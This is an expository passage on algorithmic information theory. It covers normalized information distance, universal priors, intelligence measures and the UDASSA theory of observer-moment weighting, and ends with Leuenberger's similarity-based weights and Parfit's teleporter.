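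The information distance still has a flaw as a measure of similarity. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) notes that two large and very similar objects can be as far apart as two small and very dissimilar ones. Li and colleagues give an example from biology. *E. coli* and *H. influenzae* are closely related bacteria, but their genomes have about 4,772,000 and 1,856,000 base pairs. If, for simplicity, each base carries two bits and neither genome can be compressed, the two would be about 5.8 million bits apart even if *E. coli* contained the entire *H. influenzae* genome, because of the extra material. An unrelated genome as short as that of *H. influenzae* would be only about 3.7 million bits away from *H. influenzae*, and would look like the closer relative.

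Dividing by the complexity of the more complex string corrects this:

$$\mathrm{NID}(a,b) = \frac{\max\{K(a\mid b),\,K(b\mid a)\}}{\max\{K(a),\,K(b)\}}.$$

Under the same simplifications, the distance is now about 0.61 between the two related bacteria and 1 between the unrelated pair. For identical strings, the numerator is almost zero, and so is the distance. If two strings have nothing in common, $K(a\mid b)$ is about $K(a)$ and $K(b\mid a)$ is about $K(b)$, so the distance is about 1. Two patternless strings of 1,000 bits that share only their first 600 bits have a distance of about 0.4.

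Once the information distance is normalised, it must be compared with a new class of distances. Li and colleagues consider symmetric distances between 0 and 1 that place fewer than $2^{eK(a)+1}$ strings within a distance $e$ of any string $a$. The normalised information distance is no larger than any computable distance in this class, up to a term that vanishes as the strings become more complex. So if any computable feature of this kind makes two strings similar, the normalised distance makes them similar too. *The Google Similarity Distance* adds that the feature can change from pair to pair. One pair of files may be close because they share a language and another because they share a subject, and readers can't tell which from the distance alone. Li and colleagues replaced $K$ with the output length of ordinary compression programs and used the resulting distances to build family trees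 of mammals and of 52 languages.

### Dominance, constants and ratios

All three constructions use program length as their only criterion, so nobody has to decide in advance which laws of nature are plausible, which skills make up intelligence or which features make two files alike. The Kraft inequality keeps the sum of the weights derived from these lengths finite. Every hypothesis, environment or neighbouring string can therefore have a positive weight, and dominance follows from that.

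Dominance guarantees something different in each case. In induction, no rival predictor can outperform the universal one by more than a fixed number of bits. For distances, no admissible rival can place two strings much closer together than the information distance does. In the intelligence measure, dominance means that no term of the sum exceeds the total, so $V^\pi_\mu \le 2^{K(\mu)}\,\Upsilon(\pi)$. An agent with a score of 0.001 can earn at most 0.016 in a 4-bit environment. In a 100-bit environment, the inequality allows any reward, and Alexander's objection is right on this point.

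All three also hold only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, but the constant affects some more than others. Suppose a change of machine alters every complexity by at most $c$ bits. In induction, the bound on the total error over an infinite future rises by at most $c\ln 2$. The normalised distance changes by roughly $c$ divided by the complexity of the strings, which is negligible when $c$ is a thousand bits and the complexity is a billion. In the intelligence measure, each environment's weight can change by a factor of up to $2^c$, and later terms do not compensate. If the first two environments in the table exchanged complexities, a shift of two bits each, agent A's score would fall to 0.0625 and agent B's would rise to about 0.251. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable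 agents and simple machines, though a purpose-built machine can make almost any single environment decisive.

No computer can calculate any of the three quantities exactly, because each contains $K$ or $M$. The predictions of $M$ and the normalised distance are also ratios, and a ratio can lack a one-sided approximation even when its parts have one. $M(xb)$ and $M(x)$ can each be approximated from below, but as both estimates rise, their quotient can move either way. Sterkenburg concludes that the predictors of Solomonoff and Levin are not semicomputable, although the semimeasures behind them are. They therefore cannot be the best of the semicomputable predictors, as one might have hoped. *Information Distance* (2012), which is a later paper than the one by Bennett and colleagues with the same main title, shows that the normalised distance is not semicomputable either, and that no semicomputable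 function even stays within a computable distance of it. Practical versions use compressors or limits on running time instead.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine prediction, agency and similarity in one theory. AIXI predicts its environment as if AIXI were outside it. Their agents start with a universal prior over whole universes that include the agent, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Two agents are similar to the extent that their programs can be compressed together. Two unrelated 1,000-bit programs add about 2,000 bits to the description of a universe. If 50 bits are enough to turn the first program into the second, the pair adds only about 1,050 bits, and the universe has about $2^{950}$ times the prior weight it would have if the programs were unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such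 a prior always implies some mutual information between an agent's behaviour and its surroundings, which may contain other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and cooperate.

### Answers, questions and correction by data

Hibbard points out that programs are the answers in induction but the questions in an intelligence test. An agent doing induction looks for a program that matches what it has observed, and Occam's razor favours shorter programs. In an intelligence test, the examiner puts programs to the agent as questions. Longer programs can pose harder questions, so favouring shorter ones could give most of the marks to the easiest questions, which examiners do not usually do.

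However, the formula cannot simply reverse the weights to favor complex environments. There are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, so the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. Hibbard also sees a case for the original weights, since short programs occur more often in random bits and a test might reasonably weight environments by how likely they are to occur. His finite alternative avoids the constraint by limiting the number of internal states an environment can have, so the examiner can give the more complex ones as much weight as desired.

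Legg and Hutter argue that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. A test should therefore reward agents, on average, for choosing the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decision performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for doing so.

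Another of Hibbard's results shows that some preference for predictable environments is unavoidable. He considers finite environments that never return to the same internal state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because the past of such environments carries no information about their future. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the counterpart for prediction. If we observe three values of a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, about 288 quintillion functions still fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for any new input. These theorems show that uniform weights are useless for comparing agents and for prediction, but they do not single out $2^{-K}$ from the many uneven weightings that would also let agents learn.

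For a predictor, the exact choice matters less and less, because observations keep revising it. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the errors still to come after $n$ observations. With a closely related measure of error, the expected total is at most

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the record so far. Their example is a process that shows the same image over and over, where the image has a complexity of about a million bits. Before the first showing, the ceiling on the total error is about 693,000. After a single showing, a short program can generate the rest by copying, so the ceiling drops to a small constant. A poor prior does similar one-off damage. If the reference machine makes the true process 20 bits too long, evidence that favours that process by 20 bits makes up for it, as twenty ones would against a fair coin.

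Nothing similar happens in the other two measures. AIXI revises its beliefs inside each environment, but the weights with which $\Upsilon$ adds up the results don't change, and an agent's success or failure is no evidence that a particular environment deserved more weight. The normalised distance depends only on the two strings and the reference machine. New information about the objects can change the strings that describe them, but no outcome can show that the distance between two given strings was wrong. If the reference machine was a poor choice, later results don't correct the error. Hibbard proposes to compensate by hand, writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations so that they resemble the physical world from the start.

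Even in induction, data correct the prior only where hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor each time, so their odds never change. If one takes 20 more bits to describe than the other, it remains about a million times less probable however many observations are made. The convergence theorem still holds, because it concerns only predictions of what comes next, and the two hypotheses always make the same predictions.

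## The view that a mind-state's weight is its universal probability

Two identical minds in different places make the same observations, so neither can tell from them which of the two it is. Any odds between the two places must therefore come entirely from the prior. For this reason, a view called UDASSA applies the universal prior directly to mind-states. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that you should regard your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. The cryptographers Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed the view on a mailing list between 1998 and 2005, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached it independently in 2011.

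### From universes to observers

One source of the view is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 proposal that all computable universes exist. A short program can generate them all by running every possible program in turns. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. If random bits determine the program, a universe whose shortest program has $n$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-n}$. In announcing the "everything" mailing list (1998), Dai recommended Schmidhuber's paper as a basis for discussion.

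That is a weight for universes, and an observer also needs to know how much of it goes to each observer inside. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared several answers. One gives every mind-state (an "observer-instant" in Dai's post, an "observer-moment" in Finney's later ones) the full weight of its universe. Dai discarded this at once, because a universe that merely counts 1, 2, 3 and so on has a very short program and eventually produces a number that encodes any mind-state you like. Another answer divides a universe's weight equally among its observer-moments, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. The answer that became UDASSA skips universes altogether and makes the probability of a mind-state $b$ proportional to the universal prior of the string that encodes it:

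$$P(b) = \frac{m(b)}{\sum_{b'\in O} m(b')},$$

where $O$ is the set of strings that encode observer-moments.

The set $O$ is needed because short strings have far more weight than any brain. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney states the view's central principle as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. His answer is to compare only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own. The exact boundary of $O$ doesn't affect the odds between two mind-states, since the denominator cancels.

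### A theory that contains everything

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, arrived at a similar structure from a question about physics. Theories of the world have postulated ever larger universes, and Hutter asked at what point this stops being progress. His most extreme example writes the natural numbers in binary and glues them together:

$$1,\ 10,\ 11,\ 100,\ 101,\ 110,\ 111,\ \ldots \;\to\; 11011100101110111\ldots$$

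The decimal version of this string is Champernowne's number. A tiny program prints it, and every finite string occurs in it, including one that encodes the history of our universe in the finest detail. The string predicts nothing, even though this makes it a perfect theory of everything by the usual standard. Suppose your observations so far are 0110. This pattern occurs infinitely often, and a 0 follows it as often as a 1 does. To make a prediction, you would have to know your position in the string. If the string $u$ encodes our universe, it appears in the list as number $u$, so stating its position takes about as many bits as stating $u$ itself.

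Hutter's remedy is to charge a theory for the address. A complete theory of everything consists of two programs. The first, $q$, generates the universe. The second, $s$, reads the universe and outputs what one observer sees, so it contains the observer's location and powers of perception. Hutter calls this part observer localisation. Among all pairs whose output agrees with everything the observer has seen so far, his principle selects the pair with the smallest total

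$$|q| + |s|,$$

and uses it to forecast what comes next. In the Champernowne universe $q$ is minute but $s$ is gigantic, so the theory drops from first place to last. Schmidhuber's ensemble comes out almost even. To use it, one must specify which of its programs generates our universe, and this costs as many bits as an ordinary physical theory, plus a constant.

In ordinary astronomy, specifying an observer's location takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33. A theory that moves its observers from the centre of the world to a random planet needs these 111 extra bits, but it is still the better theory if it saves more than that elsewhere, as the heliocentric model did by simplifying the orbits.

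Hutter's principle keeps only the shortest pair, whereas UDASSA's $m(b)$ sums over all programs. The principle also deals with an observer's whole stream of observations, whereas $b$ is a single moment.

### What it costs to find a brain

Dai had proposed the same division into two programs years earlier, and Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, gives the fullest account. If the first program generates the universe in $n$ bits and the second finds the observer in it and reads out the mind-state in $m$ bits, together they contribute $2^{-(n+m)}$ to the mind-state's measure (its weight under the universal prior). A single program could instead contain the mind-state literally, and whichever description is shorter contributes more.

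| Item | Number of possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One cubic metre of the observable universe | about $3.6\times10^{80}$ | 268 |
| One tenth of a second since the Big Bang | about $4.4\times10^{18}$ | 62 |
| Place and time together | | 330 |
| Laws of physics (Hutter's rough guess) | | 160,000 or fewer |
| A brain state, written out | | about $10^{16}$ |

The last figure is very uncertain. Finney (1999), in *Information content of the brain*, quotes estimates ranging from $10^{13}$ bits for the synapses of the cerebral cortex to $2\times10^{27}$ bits for all the molecules in the brain. The figure of $10^{16}$ is a round number between them.

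A program can also find a brain without coordinates. Hutter's method takes 111 bits, plus about 35 to pick out a tenth of a second in a 70-year life. That is less than half of the 330 bits needed for coordinates, but the program has to be able to recognise stars, planets and people. Any reading program must also translate a physical description into a psychological one. Finney supposes that the universe program's raw output describes space at a scale where a neuron would be the size of a galaxy, so the reader has to identify which faint changes at that scale amount to a neuron firing. He guesses that a complete reader would take less than 1,000 bits, which seems very optimistic. There is plenty of room for error, though, because a reader of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would be only a ten-millionth as long as the brain state.

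The same accounting shows why a counting program adds practically nothing to anyone's measure. Finney's example from 1999 is a program of about 100 bits that counts until it reaches a number encoding all the brain states of a human lifetime, some $10^{39}$ bits in total. Locating that number takes another $10^{39}$ bits. The accounting also answers the old worry that the vibrating atoms of a crystal, suitably interpreted, match the pattern of any mind. A program that found a mind there would have to contain the whole mind-state itself and would make no use of the crystal.

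A third kind of program simulates only a brain and gives it a script of false sensations. Finney put the input to the human senses at $5\times10^8$ bits per second, or about $10^{18}$ bits over 70 years. A program that simulates the universe needs no such script, because the simulated physics produces the sensations. He concluded that the program for a real universe is shorter than the program for a fake one if a mind contains relatively little information. At the high estimates of a mind's information, the description of the brain makes up most of both programs, and neither has a clear advantage.

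In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) defended the two-part program against the objection that the view should favour solipsism, the idea that nothing exists except one's own mind. One commenter argued that because a universe and a pointer to an observer together determine the observer's mental state, the mental state alone must be simpler than the pair. Christiano replied that this confuses an object's size with the length of its shortest description. A small region of an intricate pattern may have no shorter description than "run this rule and look here", and he expects the same to be true of brains.

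### Why copies raise the measure

Suppose that a universe contains $n$ exact copies of a mind-state, and that for each copy there is a program of length $L$ that generates the universe and finds that copy. All these programs output the same string $b$, so they contribute

$$n\cdot 2^{-L} = 2^{-(L-\log n)}$$

to $m(b)$. A mind-state with 1,024 copies therefore has as much measure as one with a single copy and a program 10 bits shorter. By the coding theorem, a program about that short must actually exist. Finney gives the intuitive reason, which is that the more copies there are, the less information it takes to hit one of them. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, had started from the same judgement about machines: two computers that independently run identical AI programs should count twice as much as one. Since the sum depends on how long the locating programs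 are, it also makes the kind of hardware matter.

The total weight stays finite even in an infinite universe. If the copies are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., a self-delimiting code for the number $k$ takes about $\log k + 2\log\log k$ bits, so copies further down the list get less weight. Programs that begin with the world program $q$ have a combined weight of at most $2^{-|q|}$, however many observers the universe contains. Christiano regards this as a major advantage, because a uniform draw from infinitely many observers is impossible.

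The calculation assumes that $L$ stays the same when copies are added. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to show what happens when it does not. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking in between. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. If programs of equal length locate the three possible wakings, the answer is 1/3. If instead one bit selects heads or tails, and tails requires a second bit to select the day, the weights are 1/2 for the waking after heads and 1/4 for each waking after tails, so the answer is 1/2. Philosophers have long argued over these two answers, and we can't tell which one UDASSA gives until someone finds out how the shortest programs work.

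### Quantum coin flips

The budget of 330 bits leaves out the results of random events. According to quantum mechanics, the laws and the initial state don't determine these results, so a program must also specify them. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in some branch of reality, and the program must specify the branch. Finney called this the one big problem he had not solved. He estimated that finding a particular observer among all the branches could take something like $2^{100}$ bits, or about $10^{30}$, which is far more than it takes to write out the brain.

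The copies argument removes most of this penalty. Suppose that a million quantum coin flips happen in a distant galaxy and leave no trace in the mind-state $b$. They produce $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ branches, all containing $b$. Specifying the branch makes each program a million bits longer, but there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such programs, so their total weight is unchanged. Only events that leave a record in $b$ reduce its weight, each by the equivalent of $-\log p$ extra bits, where $p$ is the probability of the result. For a fair coin, this is one bit. Hutter adds the same term to his formula for theories that involve chance.

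A program that writes out $b$ directly must also encode the recorded events, since no law determines them. The comparison of 330 bits with $10^{16}$ is therefore too favourable to the two-part program. A brain holds traces of many accidents, from the mutations in its owner's genes to the weather on a particular morning, and these take the same number of bits in either program. The two-part program saves bits only on what the laws make predictable, such as the chemistry that all neurons share or the agreement between what a person sees and hears. It is shorter overall only if this saving exceeds the length of the laws and the reader. The saving very probably does, but its size is unknown.

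Quantum randomness also raises an objection about predictions. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, an online post, describes an observer who has seen a million patternless quantum coin flips. According to physics, every sequence of the next 1,000 flips is equally probable. The universal prior favours simple continuations, so it should make 1,000 heads much more probable than a typical sequence. The post also argues that a hundred or so simple continuations should always outweigh all the others combined. If so, a simplicity prior could not explain what we observe, because real coin flips show no such tendency.

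The objection is half right. The hypotheses "a fair coin" and "a fair coin for a million flips, then only heads" gave the record so far the same probability, so the record can't separate them. If the second takes 30 more bits to state, the observer should give about one chance in a billion to a run of 1,000 heads, whereas physics gives it one in $10^{301}$, though nobody will ever tell these two probabilities apart by experiment.

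The further claim about the hundred simple continuations fails. A deterministic program that reproduces a million patternless flips must contain them, so it is about a million bits long. The fair-coin hypothesis incurs only the same million-bit penalty, because it gave the record a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The universal prior includes chance processes from the start, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* also notes, so simple programs can't displace the fair-coin hypothesis. Solomonoff's convergence theorem also applies to the coin, and for a 10-bit coin program it limits the total squared error over all future flips to at most about 7, plus a constant.

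Christiano gave a similar answer when a commenter asked whether he expected ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024. He said he did not, apart from a slight effect that ordinary Solomonoff induction also has. The description of someone who sees ten heads still includes the whole lawful universe, and adding an exception for those ten flips makes it longer.

The exact probabilities of quantum mechanics follow the Born rule, which gives each branch a probability equal to the squared size of its component in the quantum state. In April 2011 Christiano presented the rule as a test of his view. His later treatment builds the rule into the reading program, which draws a branch at random with these probabilities. This makes the view consistent with quantum mechanics, but a reading program with a different rule would have fit the view equally well, so the agreement is not much evidence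 for the view.

### A world program and a locating program

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning but doubts that anyone knows what it implies about observers. Its advocates usually assume that the shortest programs for our observations compute a world and then extract one observer's experience from it, and that these programs have a separate stretch of bits for each job. Without the second assumption, one can't hold the world fixed and compare observers by the length of their locators. In *UD + ASSA* (2005), Finney writes that he strongly suspects that programs of this form contribute most, but he doesn't claim to have proved either assumption.

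Carlsmith illustrates how the second assumption could fail. A program might use the bits of the world program twice, first as laws of physics and then as coordinates. Specifying the place with those coordinates would take only a short extra instruction, while most other places would need their coordinates written out in full. Anyone living at that place would have far more measure just because its coordinates happened to match the bits of the world program.

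The first assumption is also open to doubt, because a program can describe a mind in many ways besides writing it out or computing our universe. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates. A shorter program might produce the same mental state by computing a smaller and cruder world.

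Such a rival could save only a limited number of bits. Suppose that physics, followed by a random choice of place and time, produces the mind-state $b$ with probability $P(b)$. Since the universal weights of all strings add up to at most one, the chance of drawing a state with $m(b) \ge 2^k P(b)$ is at most $2^{-k}$. Living human brains occupy roughly one in $2^{260}$ of the cells in the table above, so with $k = 300$, at most about one brain state in $2^{40}$, or a trillion, can meet this condition. For the rest, the shortest program can be shorter than the two-part program by at most the length of the laws and the reader, plus about 300 bits.

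This does not establish that the two-part program has the most weight. If the laws and the reader take a million bits, a rival program could be up to a million bits shorter and have up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times the weight. The calculation also relies on the premise that physics produced our mind-states, and Carlsmith suspects that the usual arguments are circular in just this way.

These doubts do not affect Christiano's definition, because he applies the prior to the mental state itself and does not require programs to have any particular form. The conclusions about copies and locations are less secure, because they depend on which locating program is shortest, and Carlsmith complains that people consider only the few that come to mind. For example, a locator that picks a random point in space and time favours worlds with many observers, while one that picks a random observer does not.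 When someone weighs the pros and cons of an ordinary decision, the rough calculation at least resembles the ideal one, but Carlsmith thinks a guess about the shortest locator has no such connection to the real answer.

### Dai's reasons for giving the view up

UDASSA gives the probability of being in a mind-state, but people making plans want to know what they will experience next. Dai later illustrated this gap with an example in which someone copies you and then copies the copy. The probability that you end up as the original is 1/2 if you follow the splits one at a time, since the second split affects only the copy, but 1/3 if you count the three people who exist at the end. Each mind-state's measure is the same under either answer, because nothing in the theory connects a mind-state to its successors.

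A consistent supporter can reply that no connection exists. Dai (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, took this position when Finney asked whether consciousness jumps from a modern man to a Roman slave between one random draw and the next. Dai answered that it neither jumps nor flows forward, and that the impression of flow is an illusion. Finney also asked whether he would notice if a detailed scan of his brain briefly doubled his measure. Dai thought he would not, because nobody can experience their own measure directly. The reply is coherent, but it doesn't answer the question most people would bring to the view, which is how probable their next state is given their present one. *Law without law* (2017) starts from that question instead.

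By 2007 Dai had rejected the view, and his main argument was about decisions. In the thought experiment, which he reposted in *udt2 and against ud assa*, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it shows 0, makes 90 extra copies of you. You must then guess whether it shows 0, and a correct guess earns money for your family. The ten equally probable outcomes contain 100 copies of you in total, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows 0. Random selection from all observer-moments therefore gives a probability of 0.91 that the die shows 0. Dai would still guess that it doesn't, because that answer earns his family money in nine of the ten worlds.

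Several readers replied that the probability of 0.91 might still be right. The family receives the money once per world, however many copies give the correct answer. If the 91 copies share the credit for one payment, guessing 0 is worth $0.91 \times 1/91 = 0.01$ payments, and guessing otherwise is worth $0.09$. The ratio is again one to nine. Another reader questioned the 0.91 itself. If it takes extra bits to specify which of the 91 copies you are, then the copies only divide the measure of the original, and the probability of a 0 stays at 0.1. So the example does not refute UDASSA, but it does show that the measure of one's own mind-state is a poor guide to action unless one also tracks who benefits and how often.

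Dai drew a stronger conclusion, that the probability of being a particular copy is unnecessary. He later adopted updateless decision theory, which he had developed. Under this theory, an agent evaluates each choice by what would follow if every instance of its decision procedure made that choice. In the die example, the agent compares the policies of guessing 0 and guessing otherwise across all ten worlds, without considering which copy it is.

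Dai (2007) criticized the universal distribution in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and he saw no reason to pick any one distribution as the objective measure of reality. Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* also lists the lack of a unique distribution among the difficulties. Dai also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics. Worlds that no program can generate might exist, and the universal distribution gives them no weight. He tried a replacement that measured the length of descriptions in set theory, but faced the same question of which formal system to use.

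The die example suggested to him that no objective measure was needed. If nobody draws observers at random, there is no distribution to draw them from. An agent's choices still affect a set of outcomes, and each outcome has a weight that expresses how much the agent cares about it. Two agents can then have different weights without either being mistaken.

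## The view that minds should weight each other by algorithmic similarity

Dai came to think that each agent decides for itself how much to care about each outcome. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017, revised from a 2014 draft), Leuenberger instead tries to derive that amount from the universal prior. For an agent now in mind-state $a$, the weight $w(b\mid a)$ is how much the pleasure or suffering in mind-state $b$ should count. The same formula applies whether $b$ belongs to the same person tomorrow or to a stranger. Roughly, the weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe $b$ given $a$. Leuenberger hopes that these weights can settle whether a teleporter kills its passenger and whether selfishness is rational.

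### An agent that its environment computes

The theory's model of an agent comes from *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012). AIXI runs on a computer outside its environment, so nothing in that environment can damage its memory or rewrite its program. Orseau and Ring first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things can change them. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so the agent has only the time and memory that the environment provides.

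The agent is now just a region of the world whose contents change from step to step. If $\pi_t$ stands for the contents at step $t$, the value of a history up to that point is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ next, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that keeps the total finite. The equation has no separate term for actions because whatever the agent does is part of what the world computes. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the world is a grid of cells that follow a simple rule, and the utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Stray patterns fly in and can destroy it. The best agent is the starting arrangement of cells whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to learn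 about its surroundings to survive.

Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary between agent and world soon blurs, and that $\pi_t$ is then best seen as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, though they leave open which part that should be. Treating one's future self as an ordinary part of the world also has dangers. In a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a model based on formal logic in which naive versions of such an agent can put off an important task forever.

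Hutter's observer localisation outputs the data stream from the senses. Leuenberger has it output the state of the whole brain instead, and counts that state as the experience, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. The brain's state also determines how the person will act, so a single string, the mind-state, serves as both experience and strategy. Present pleasure and suffering influence behaviour, so the string must also reflect them. This lets him replace the utility of a whole history with the utility $u(b)$ of a single mind-state, which he takes to be the pleasure in it minus the suffering.

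### Two random draws from one tape

Leuenberger replaces $\rho$ with the universal prior. A universal monotone machine takes coin flips as its program and writes a sequence of mind-states $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ on its output tape. The states need not be in chronological order or belong to one person. Most random programs write strings that don't resemble any mind. Leuenberger accepts this, but replies that an agent can ignore strings that have almost no feeling or that its actions cannot affect.

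An agent knows its present mind-state $a$ but not where on the tape it stands. Leuenberger gives position $n$ the prior probability $m(n)$, and writes $N$ for the unknown position. The probability of finding $a$ there is then

$$P(\sigma_N = a) = \sum_n m(n)\,P(\sigma_n = a),$$

which equals $m(a)$ up to a constant factor. A program for the tape and a program for the position combine into a program for $a$, and conversely any program for $a$ can write $a$ in first place. So far this agrees with UDASSA.

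The expected total utility adds up the utilities of everything on the tape, with a discount $\gamma_n$ for position $n$. Collecting the terms that belong to the same mind-state gives

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \gamma_n\,u(\sigma_n)\,\Big|\,\sigma_N=a\Big] = \sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b),$$

where $w(b\mid a)$ is the expected sum of the discounts at all positions that hold $b$. For the discount Leuenberger chooses $\gamma_n = m(n)$, a variant of one that Hutter proposed. By dominance, it never falls below a fixed fraction of any computable discount with a finite sum, so it is as farsighted as a discount can be.

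A toy machine with three programs shows what the weights measure. Each program writes two mind-states, and each position has a probability and a discount of 1/2.

| Program | Chance of flipping it | Mind-states on the tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $a$, $b$ |
| 10 | 1/4 | $a$, $c$ |
| 11 | 1/4 | $c$, $b$ |

An agent in state $a$ can rule out the third program, and the first is now twice as probable as the second. State $b$ fills one of the two places on the first tape, so $w(b\mid a) = 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$. Similarly, $w(c\mid a) = 1/6$, and the present state has a weight of 1/2. If $a$ is neutral, $b$ has utility 6 and $c$ has utility $-6$, then $V(a) = 2 - 1 = 1$.

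Since the discount has the same form as the prior over positions, discounting amounts to drawing a second position $N'$ from the same tape. The weight is the probability that the second draw finds $b$, given that the first found $a$:

$$w(b\mid a) = \frac{P(\sigma_N=a,\ \sigma_{N'}=b)}{P(\sigma_N=a)}.$$

The numerator equals $m(a,b)$ up to a constant factor. One program for the tape and two for the positions combine into a program for the pair, and conversely any program for the pair can write $a$ and $b$ in the first two places. Hence, again up to a constant factor,

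$$w(b\mid a) = \frac{m(a,b)}{m(a)}.$$

Leuenberger's own derivation contains two slips that cancel, so its result is correct. In one line he leaves the probabilities of the positions at their prior values, although learning $a$ should have changed them. In a later line he divides by $P(\sigma_N=a)$ where his formula has $P(\sigma_i=a)$.

### The last step, and the bits it loses

Leuenberger then takes one step more and concludes that $w(b\mid a)$ equals $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$ up to a constant factor. This step fails. By the coding theorem, the negative logarithm of $m(a,b)/m(a)$ is $K(a,b) - K(a)$ up to a constant. By the chain rule, that is $K(b\mid a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the shortest program for $a$. The correct result is therefore

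$$w(b\mid a) = 2^{-K(b\mid a^*)}\quad\text{up to a constant factor.}$$

Vitányi proved that no conditional coding theorem holds for essentially this ratio, $m(a,b)/m(a)$. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, defines conditional probability as such a ratio, which makes the chain rule exact by definition. But the result no longer corresponds to the shortest program that turns $a$ into $b$.

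$2^{-K(b\mid a)}$ can understate the weight, but it can't overstate it by more than a constant factor, because $a$ is computable from $a^*$ and so $K(b\mid a^*)$ never exceeds $K(b\mid a)$ by more than a constant. The understatement can be as large as Gács's logarithmic gap. For a brain state of $10^{16}$ bits, this gap is on the order of 53 bits, or a factor of $10^{16}$ in the weight. Nobody knows whether any mind-state has a gap that large.

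The difference between $a$ and $a^*$ also has a physical meaning in this theory. Leuenberger assumes that the shortest program for a real person's mind-state is a world program followed by a locating program. If so, $a^*$ contains the laws of physics and a method for reading minds, and reaching any other mind in the same universe from it takes little more than a new address. Starting from $a$ alone requires recovering $a^*$ first, which can take about 20 extra bits for a program of a million bits. These 20 bits cancel in the ratio of the weights of $b$ and $c$ if both have to be reached through $a^*$. If $b$ can be reached directly from $a$ and $c$ cannot, the formula with $K(b\mid a)$ underweights $c$ by a factor of up to a million.

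Nothing earlier in the derivation depends on the last step, so one can fix it simply by using $K(b\mid a^*)$ or keeping the ratio $m(a,b)/m(a)$.

### Weights and the similarity metric

To connect his weights with similarity, Leuenberger multiplies the weights that two mind-states give each other. Apart from logarithmic terms,

$$-\log\big(w(b\mid a)\,w(a\mid b)\big) = K(b\mid a) + K(a\mid b).$$

He then notes that the right-hand side is of the same order as $K(a,b)\cdot\mathrm{NID}(a,b)$, the joint complexity times the normalised information distance. It lies between one and two times that product. He concludes that the more similar two mind-states are, the more weight they give each other.

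That conclusion needs a qualification, because the factor $K(a,b)$ undoes the normalisation. If two mind-states each have a complexity of a million bits, and it takes 100 bits to get from either one to the other, their normalised distance is 0.0001 and the product of their weights is $2^{-200}$. Two states of a billion bits each that are 100,000 bits apart in both directions have the same normalised distance, but the product of their weights is $2^{-200{,}000}$. The weights therefore depend on the number of bits between two minds rather than the proportion of their content that they share. The product also doesn't show how unequal its two factors can be, since the simpler state always receives more weight than it gives.

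### Teletransporters and uploads

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth while scanning it, sends the data to Mars at the speed of light, and builds an exact replica there from new matter. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, and others as death followed by the creation of someone else. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, roughly the continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity itself.

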